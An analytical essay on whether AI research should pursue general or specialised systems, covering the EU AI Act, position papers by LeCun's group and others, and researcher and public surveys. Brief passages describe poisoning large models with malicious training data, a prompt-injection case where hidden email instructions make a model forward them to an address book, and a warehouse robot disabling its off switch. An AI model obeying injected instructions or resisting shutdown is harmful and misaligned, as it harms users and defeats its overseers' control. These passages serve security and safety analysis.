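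The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which it defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The definition sets no minimum number of tasks, and a minimum would help little, because the count depends on how people describe the tasks.

In practice, officials rely on things they can measure. In 2025 the European Commission published a rule of thumb that a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that can only transcribe speech does not count, even if its training exceeded that threshold. A general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations is legally presumed to pose a "systemic risk", and its developer must also assess and reduce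 that risk.

The rule of thumb works reasonably well for chatbots, which are clearly broad, but less well for dangerous specialised systems. A large model that designs proteins would not meet it, because the model generates neither language nor pictures. Yet biological design tools may increase the harm that an expert could do, as Sandbrink argued. A law that singles out general-purpose systems therefore needs separate rules for such tools.

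El-Mhamdi and colleagues complain that the Act is stricter with some specialised systems than with general ones, and they blame intensive lobbying by companies that make large models. They compare this to giving a family doctor more freedom than an ophthalmologist to operate on a patient's eye.

The comparison is only partly fair. Under the Act, software for ranking job applicants must meet demanding standards for data quality and human oversight that don't apply to a chatbot as such. But these standards apply because hiring decisions matter, not because the software is narrow, so a company that turns a chatbot into a product for ranking applicants takes on the same duties. In the medical comparison, anyone who wanted to operate on an eye would need the ophthalmologist's licence. The complaint is more convincing when a manager pastes applications into an ordinary chatbot and asks for the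 best candidate. The manager's company may be legally responsible, but regulators are unlikely to find out, and nobody designed the chatbot for that job.

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI as well as systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to Reason magazine's November article *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* The advantage of listing traits over using a general definition is that a court can examine each trait without deciding how general the whole system is. But today's systems are already broad and capable, so a list that catches dangerous systems early may also catch ordinary products, as the article's title suggests.

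Reason also reported that Casar's priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Such a ban would restrict an activity, so regulators would not need to measure generality. It would also cover much more than self-modifying agents, including the development services in Drexler's scheme, which build better AI without modifying themselves. Legislators would therefore have to decide how much of AI development people must still do.

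## What researchers and the public say the aim should be

Leading AI companies adopted AGI as their aim while researchers were still arguing about what it meant. Three position papers, which report no new experiments, argue that the field should aim for something else. El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and Mariame Tighanimine co-wrote two of them, so the three papers aren't three independent opinions.

### AGI as the field's guiding goal

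Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe six "traps" that make it harder for researchers to choose good goals. They argue that talk of AGI makes all six worse, though they don't blame AGI for creating them.

| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People use one word for different goals | Companies, journalists and researchers all write about "AGI" as if they agreed on its meaning |
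| Supercharging bad science | Vague concepts lead to claims that nobody can test | Researchers describe a model that links objects to their visual context as showing "imagination" |
| Presuming value-neutrality | People treat a choice about values as a technical one | Mathematicians define intelligence without asking which abilities matter to people |
| Goal lottery | Incentives or luck decide which goals people pursue | Researchers chase top benchmark scores because these bring money and reputation |
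| Generality debt | People rely on a system's flexibility to put off decisions | See below |
| Normalised exclusion | Affected people and other disciplines have no say | Few universities have the computing power to take part |

"Generality debt" takes its name from technical debt, the extra work that programmers face later when they take a shortcut now. Suppose a city council buys a general chatbot for all its departments. Because the chatbot can handle any topic, the council can start using it without deciding which rules it must cover, how often it may be wrong or who checks its answers. The council would have had to decide all this when ordering a system for housing benefit alone. If a resident later loses a home because of the chatbot's bad advice, staff then have to write the rules, design the tests and review thousands of old conversations.

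Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including the number of tasks a system can do, its ability to learn any task, and its success on data unlike its training data. A researcher who reports "greater generality" without saying which meaning they intend leaves readers unsure what improved. Broad claims also make testing harder, because engineers normally test a product under the conditions in which people will use it, and nobody can do that for a system that its makers advertise as working in any environment.

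However, the council could have avoided the debt by limiting the chatbot to housing benefit and planning first. A general system makes it easy to postpone decisions but doesn't make it necessary.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reject AGI as a guiding goal, even with a better definition. Morris and colleagues' levels of AGI, for example, separate breadth from skill and autonomy, and link stages of progress to particular risks, much as the car industry does with its levels of driving automation. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that this helps with some of the traps, and they don't rule out a version of AGI that avoids the rest. But they argue that people often want AGI because it would unite the field, which conflicts with having many specific goals. People also attach utopian and dystopian ideas to the words "intelligence" and "generality", however carefully anyone defines them. And researchers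 who pursue AGI can lose sight of whether the technology meets anybody's needs.

The conflict with specific goals is a good reason not to give everyone the same goal, but one company could still pursue a well-defined AGI while others worked on something else. The problem of hype mostly concerns the name "AGI". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues advise being specific, but if the field wants a single goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting people. That goal fits poorly with their advice and is vaguer than Morris and colleagues' levels of AGI.

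None of the six traps is evidence that general systems work worse than specialised ones or do more harm. People who build specialised systems can fall into most of them too. For instance, researchers were chasing scores on ImageNet long before general models existed. The paper is most useful as advice to state exactly what a project is for.

### Whether human intelligence is general

Goldfeder and colleagues propose a single new goal, which they call superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system with this intelligence could adapt to outperform people at any task they can do, and to perform useful tasks they can't. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and one of the paper's four authors, publicly defended its central claim in December 2025, when he was about to leave his post as Meta's chief AI scientist.

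LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence doesn't exist because even human intelligence is specialised. He argued that people think they are general because they can't imagine the problems they can't solve. According to Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025), he pointed out that calculators beat people at arithmetic and many animals beat people at other tasks. He also gave the example of chess, where people lack the memory to explore a large tree of possible moves.

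Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree. But he described the brain as an approximate Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program), which could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it remarkable that people had invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. In a follow-up quoted in Crypto India Magazine's *Demis Hassabis and Yann LeCun Clash*, LeCun answered that he objected to using "general" to mean "human level".

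Goldfeder and colleagues respond that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, and can therefore handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. For example, a grid of 100 squares, each black or white, can form $2^{100}$ pictures, or about $10^{30}$. Storing an arbitrary rule that sorts these pictures into "yes" and "no" takes one bit per picture. A brain that stored 32 bits at each of 100 trillion connections would hold about $3 \times 10^{15}$ bits, and the rule would need about 400 trillion times as many.

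LeCun is therefore right that people could never learn most possible rules. But nearly all of these rules have no pattern, like the problems that dominate the average in the no-free-lunch theorem, and nobody has any use for them. Hassabis is right that people can learn to solve an enormous variety of problems that do have patterns. The two mostly disagreed about which problems to count.

The chess example doesn't settle the question either, because it concerns how well people play chess, not how many things they can learn. A chess program can beat Magnus Carlsen, but he could also learn an unrelated skill such as plumbing.

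### Adaptation as a goal

A system that could adapt to any useful task would be general by most measures that researchers use. El-Mhamdi and colleagues, for example, define a general system as one that outside users can ask for a huge number of things. Goldfeder and colleagues say their definition is closest to Chollet's, which also rewards fast learning, but they refuse to call such a system "general".

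LeCun and his co-authors' proposal is better understood as combining a general learner with specialised products. They write that the AI that folds proteins shouldn't be the one that folds laundry, yet one adaptable system could produce both. They also accept that adapting to many tasks requires generic knowledge, and they recommend learning it from unlabelled data, as developers of general language models do in pretraining. They differ from those developers mainly in preferring models that predict a compact description of the world over models that predict the next fragment of text.

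They argue that errors accumulate when a model produces text one fragment at a time. If the chance of an error at each step is $e$, the chance that all $n$ steps are correct is

$$(1-e)^n$$

With an error rate of one in 1,000 per step, the chance of making no errors is 37% after 1,000 steps and less than one in 20,000 after 10,000 steps. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them. Reasoning models do correct errors, especially when a program can detect them.

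Goldfeder and colleagues would measure progress by learning speed, to avoid an endless list of tests. But somebody still has to choose the tasks used to test learning speed. The paper restricts the goal to tasks with "utility" and leaves that term undefined. Learning speed can also be misleading, because a system that has already practised a thousand board games will probably learn a new one faster than a system that has practised none, even if the experienced system learns less from each hour of practice. Chollet's measure is better on this point because it corrects for earlier practice.

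They also support specialisation with an argument from nature. A trait that helps an organism in one setting often hurts it in another, and competition removes organisms that fall too far behind. Companies and AI systems face similar pressure, which is a reason to expect specialists where conditions are stable. The same reasoning can favour generalists where conditions keep changing. Rats and crows, for example, do well with broad diets because the conditions around them keep changing.

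The new goal would make little difference to safety. A system that can quickly learn to outperform people at any task could also learn hacking or manipulation, and the definition doesn't limit its autonomy. The Decoder reports that LeCun doesn't think being intelligent makes a system want to dominate. That is a fair reply to people who think intelligence brings ambition, but the argument from instrumental convergence doesn't depend on such a desire, as in the earlier example of the warehouse robot that disabled its switch only to sort more parcels.

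### Security, modules and the division of labour

El-Mhamdi and colleagues begin their case for specialisation by arguing that the best-known objections to it don't apply to algorithms. Repetitive factory work bores people, injures them and deprives their jobs of meaning, but algorithms presumably don't suffer in this way.

Their main technical argument is that large models are less secure. Developers can add random noise to every parameter during training to stop a model from revealing whose data it was trained on. If the noise in each of $d$ parameters has a typical size of 1, its total size is about $\sqrt{d}$, which is 10 for 100 parameters and 1,000 for a million. More noise makes the model less accurate.

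A model with more parameters is also easier to corrupt with malicious training data. Defenders usually discard contributions that lie unusually far from the average. In a model with a million parameters, honest contributions might also lie about 1,000 units from the average, because each differs from it a little in every direction. An attacker can then shift a contribution 1,000 units in a single harmful direction without making it stand out.

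But both problems come from size, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that a specialised system can also have trillions of parameters. Their argument about data applies more directly to breadth. A model that must do everything needs varied text from all over the web, and the more varied the text, the harder it is to recognise malicious or private documents.

They also draw on software engineering, where programmers divide a complicated system into modules with clearly defined jobs. The hash function SHA-256, for example, only turns files into short fingerprints. Because its job is so narrow, experts have been able to study it for decades, and nearly all modern software relies on it. A narrow module also needs few permissions. A program that only sorts incoming email does not need permission to send any. If a language model can both read and answer messages, an attacker can hide instructions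 in one message that make the model forward them to everyone in the address book.

This is good advice, and better isolation would have prevented several of the break-ins during security tests. But the advice mostly concerns what a system is allowed to do. A company can put a general model inside a module that only sorts email and cannot send it. Under El-Mhamdi and colleagues' definition, that module would be specialised, because its users can ask for only one thing.

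Their economic argument starts with Adam Smith's pin factory, where dividing the work into eighteen operations let each worker produce far more. David Ricardo later showed that a country can gain from trade even with a partner that is worse at producing everything. The same can hold for software. Suppose a general system can translate 100 pages or review 50 contracts in an hour, and a specialised translator can translate 60 pages or review 10 contracts. If each spends half the hour on each task, together they produce 80 pages and 30 reviews. If the specialist only translates, and the general system spends 12 minutes translating and 48 minutes reviewing, they produce 80 pages and 40 reviews.

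Ricardo treated the number of countries as fixed, but a company can copy software. Two copies of the general system could produce 80 pages and 60 reviews in the same hour. The specialist is worth keeping only if it costs less to run than another copy of the general system, as small specialised models often do.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues also warn against specialising too far. They borrow the word "hypertelia" from biology, where it describes an organ that has grown so large that it gets in the way, such as a deer's antlers. A fraud detector tuned perfectly to one country's card payments might similarly become useless when people start paying by phone. The risk grows when developers automate specialisation and divide work into ever smaller pieces. Somebody, or some "meta-algorithm", then has to decide what each piece specialises in, which requires a broad view of the whole job. A very fine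 division of labour may therefore need something general to organise it. Ngo made much the same objection to Drexler's services.

### The case for generality

The computer scientist Richard Sutton made the best-known argument for general methods in a short 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson". He wrote that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision built their own knowledge into their programs, which helped for a while. General methods that could use increasing computing power, mainly search and learning, then overtook those programs. The lesson was bitter because much careful work did not matter in the long run.

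Sutton's argument favours general methods, but not necessarily general systems. DeepMind used one method, with almost no human knowledge, to train AlphaZero to play chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but it trained a separate network for each game. Goldfeder and colleagues can therefore accept the bitter lesson and still favour specialised systems. They argue that as computing power grows, developers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts their structure, but the system will still do better if it concentrates on proteins.

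Other arguments concern what a single broad system could do for people. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI describes AGI as generally smarter than humans and expects it to increase abundance, speed up the economy and help discover new scientific knowledge. It says everyone could get help with "almost any cognitive task". It also lists misuse, drastic accidents and social disruption as serious risks. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expressed similar hopes and fears on a World Economic Forum podcast about AGI, where he mentioned curing cancer, eradicating tropical diseases and understanding the universe.

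A system that can help with almost any task is useful because of its breadth, since people don't have to find and learn a new tool each time. The other benefits depend more on capability than on breadth. For example, a system that cured cancer would be just as welcome if it could do nothing else.

General-purpose systems can also help with problems their developers did not foresee. If a new crop disease appears, there may be too few examples to train a specialised system, but a general-purpose one can read about similar diseases, suggest experiments and write software to analyse the results. The robot experiments support a modest version of this argument, since training on more varied robot bodies helped with unfamiliar ones.

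Morris and colleagues argue for measuring generality. Their levels of AGI classify systems by what they can do, not how they work inside, and they want tests based on tasks that people value in real life. They prefer a series of stages to a single endpoint so that governments and companies can prepare for each stage. Goldfeder and colleagues object that no system with finite resources could do everything well, but this objection doesn't apply to the levels, which require only a wide range of tasks. However, the levels provide no basis for deciding which one researchers should aim for.

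Some critics doubt that any of these arguments supports generality itself. If people would lose nothing by having a collection of narrow systems that together had every ability they hope for from AGI, then they want those abilities rather than generality itself, and they could choose the cheapest or safest way to get them.

The ability to deal with unforeseen problems is the hardest to supply with narrow systems, because nobody can build one for a problem that nobody has thought of. A system that starts with 100 skills, and can use each to learn a neighbouring skill and go on from there, could eventually have far more than a system with 1,000 fixed skills. How long this chain of learning can continue matters more than how many skills a system starts with. A long chain would show that generality is useful, but the same system could also learn dangerous skills that its developers hadn't thought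 of.

Others argue instead that AGI is coming anyway, because companies are competing to build it or because larger models become broader without anyone planning it. People can believe these predictions while wishing they were false. Policy could also change the outcome. In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre expects that limits on computing power would lead companies to make their smaller systems better, more diverse and more specialised.

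### What researchers say in surveys

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). Two-thirds were in academia and 19% in corporate research, and just over half were in North America. 77% prioritised designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over directly pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), and 23% prioritised AGI.

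This result doesn't show support for specialised systems, because the two options aren't opposites. Somebody could try to build an AGI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, while a specialised system for designing poisons would have an unacceptable one. Respondents to the AAAI survey could choose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered those on reasoning and 31% those on AI with a physical body, so the figures on AGI may come from a self-selected part of the sample.

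Other answers suggest that most respondents were not against AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 70% opposed halting research until safety mechanisms were in place, while 82% thought that AGI developed by private companies should be under public control. If the same people answered the questions on priorities and on halting research, at least 47% opposed a halt but did not want AGI to be the priority. The survey also found that 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Researchers might answer differently today, because the survey came before general models won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad.

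A much larger survey in the summer of 2024 found AI researchers divided. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed responses from 4,260 people who had recently published papers on AI, about 4% of the 99,516 invited. It found that 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% neither agreed nor disagreed. Tech Brew (2025) reports from the same survey that 29% wanted AI to develop as quickly as possible, while about 40% did not.

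People who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely than those who didn't to want fast development. They were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5%, compared with 1%) and less likely to name hype (2%, compared with 10%). This belief therefore goes with both enthusiasm and fear, so we can't tell from it whether a person wants AGI.

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked which areas of AI deserve more government money. Researchers clearly favoured health care and education and were much less enthusiastic about military uses. A majority thought the technology industry plays too big a role in setting research priorities. These answers fit the call for specific goals better than any answer about AGI does, though a general system could serve both health care and education.

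Few researchers may see intelligent machines as their aim. In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) collected 303 complete responses from people in language technology, machine learning, neuroscience and related fields, most of them academics. Only 16.2% said developing intelligent systems was one of their research goals, and 29% considered current language models intelligent.

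When these researchers chose which criteria matter for intelligence, 86% selected generalisation and 83% selected adaptability. People who picked one tended to pick the other (the correlation was 0.45, the highest for any pair). This suggests that what Goldfeder and colleagues call adaptation is close to what many researchers mean by generality. But some correlation was almost certain because the survey defined the two criteria so similarly, with generalisation as handling new types of data and situations and adaptability as handling new tasks and environments.

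All three surveys reached mostly academics, while companies build the largest models. The surveys are therefore better evidence of the research community's views than of the views of the people who set those companies' goals.

### What the public says

The public is less optimistic than researchers. In a 2023 survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics, which O'Donovan and colleagues used for comparison, 28% of people thought that the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, compared with 9% of the researchers. The three leading concerns in both groups were disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime, and narrow systems can contribute to all of them.

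Polls on advanced AI mostly ask about superintelligence. In a 2023 poll of American voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 63% wanted regulation to prevent superintelligent AI, and 67% thought research into more powerful models should be regulated (PC Gamer, *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*). In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre co-founded and which campaigns for limits on AI, published a poll of 2,000 American adults. In it, 64% said developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it.

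These results show strong public support for limits on very capable AI. They provide almost no evidence about whether people want general or specialised systems, because a superhuman system could be narrow. Stockfish, for example, has played chess far better than any human for years, though few people who fear superintelligence have it in mind.

The public also seems to understand the terms differently from researchers. Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in 2023 the median American forecast was two years until AGI, five until human-level AI and five until superintelligence. Most researchers use "AGI" for something at least as capable as a person, so it should not arrive before human-level AI. Many respondents probably took "AGI" to mean something weaker, perhaps a chatbot that can talk about anything.

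Small changes in the wording of a question can also change the answer. In *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 71% of respondents supported government regulation that slows AI development, but 37% opposed it when researchers asked about opposition instead. If the wording had no effect, at most 29% could have opposed it.

### Breadth, capability or autonomy

Researchers' answers also depend on wording. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, 2,778 researchers forecast when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close.

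The survey also asked how likely advanced AI is to cause human extinction or a similar disaster. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave it at least a 10% chance. O'Donovan and colleagues think asking for such probabilities hides how uncertain and diverse researchers' views are. They instead asked respondents to name their single biggest worry, and only about 3% named existential risk. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already a problem.

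The Expert Survey's question is about machines that can do every task unaided and better than people, so it combines breadth with capability and a good deal of autonomy. The answers don't show which of the three each respondent expected to take longest. O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately left AGI undefined, so their 51% may include some people who expect a broad assistant that waits for instructions and others who expect a machine that runs companies by itself. OpenAI's descriptions of AGI vary in a similar way. Its charter calls AGI "highly autonomous", while its later description, "generally smarter than humans", leaves autonomy out.

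One respondent to O'Donovan and colleagues' survey did distinguish the three properties, and feared that people would lose power as the "agency, capability, and generality" of AI systems increase. A pollster could find out which of these matters most to people by varying one at a time. To test generality, for instance, the pollster could describe one system that does ten jobs and ten systems that do one job each, all equally skilled and equally closely supervised, and ask which people would prefer. None of the questions above includes that comparison.
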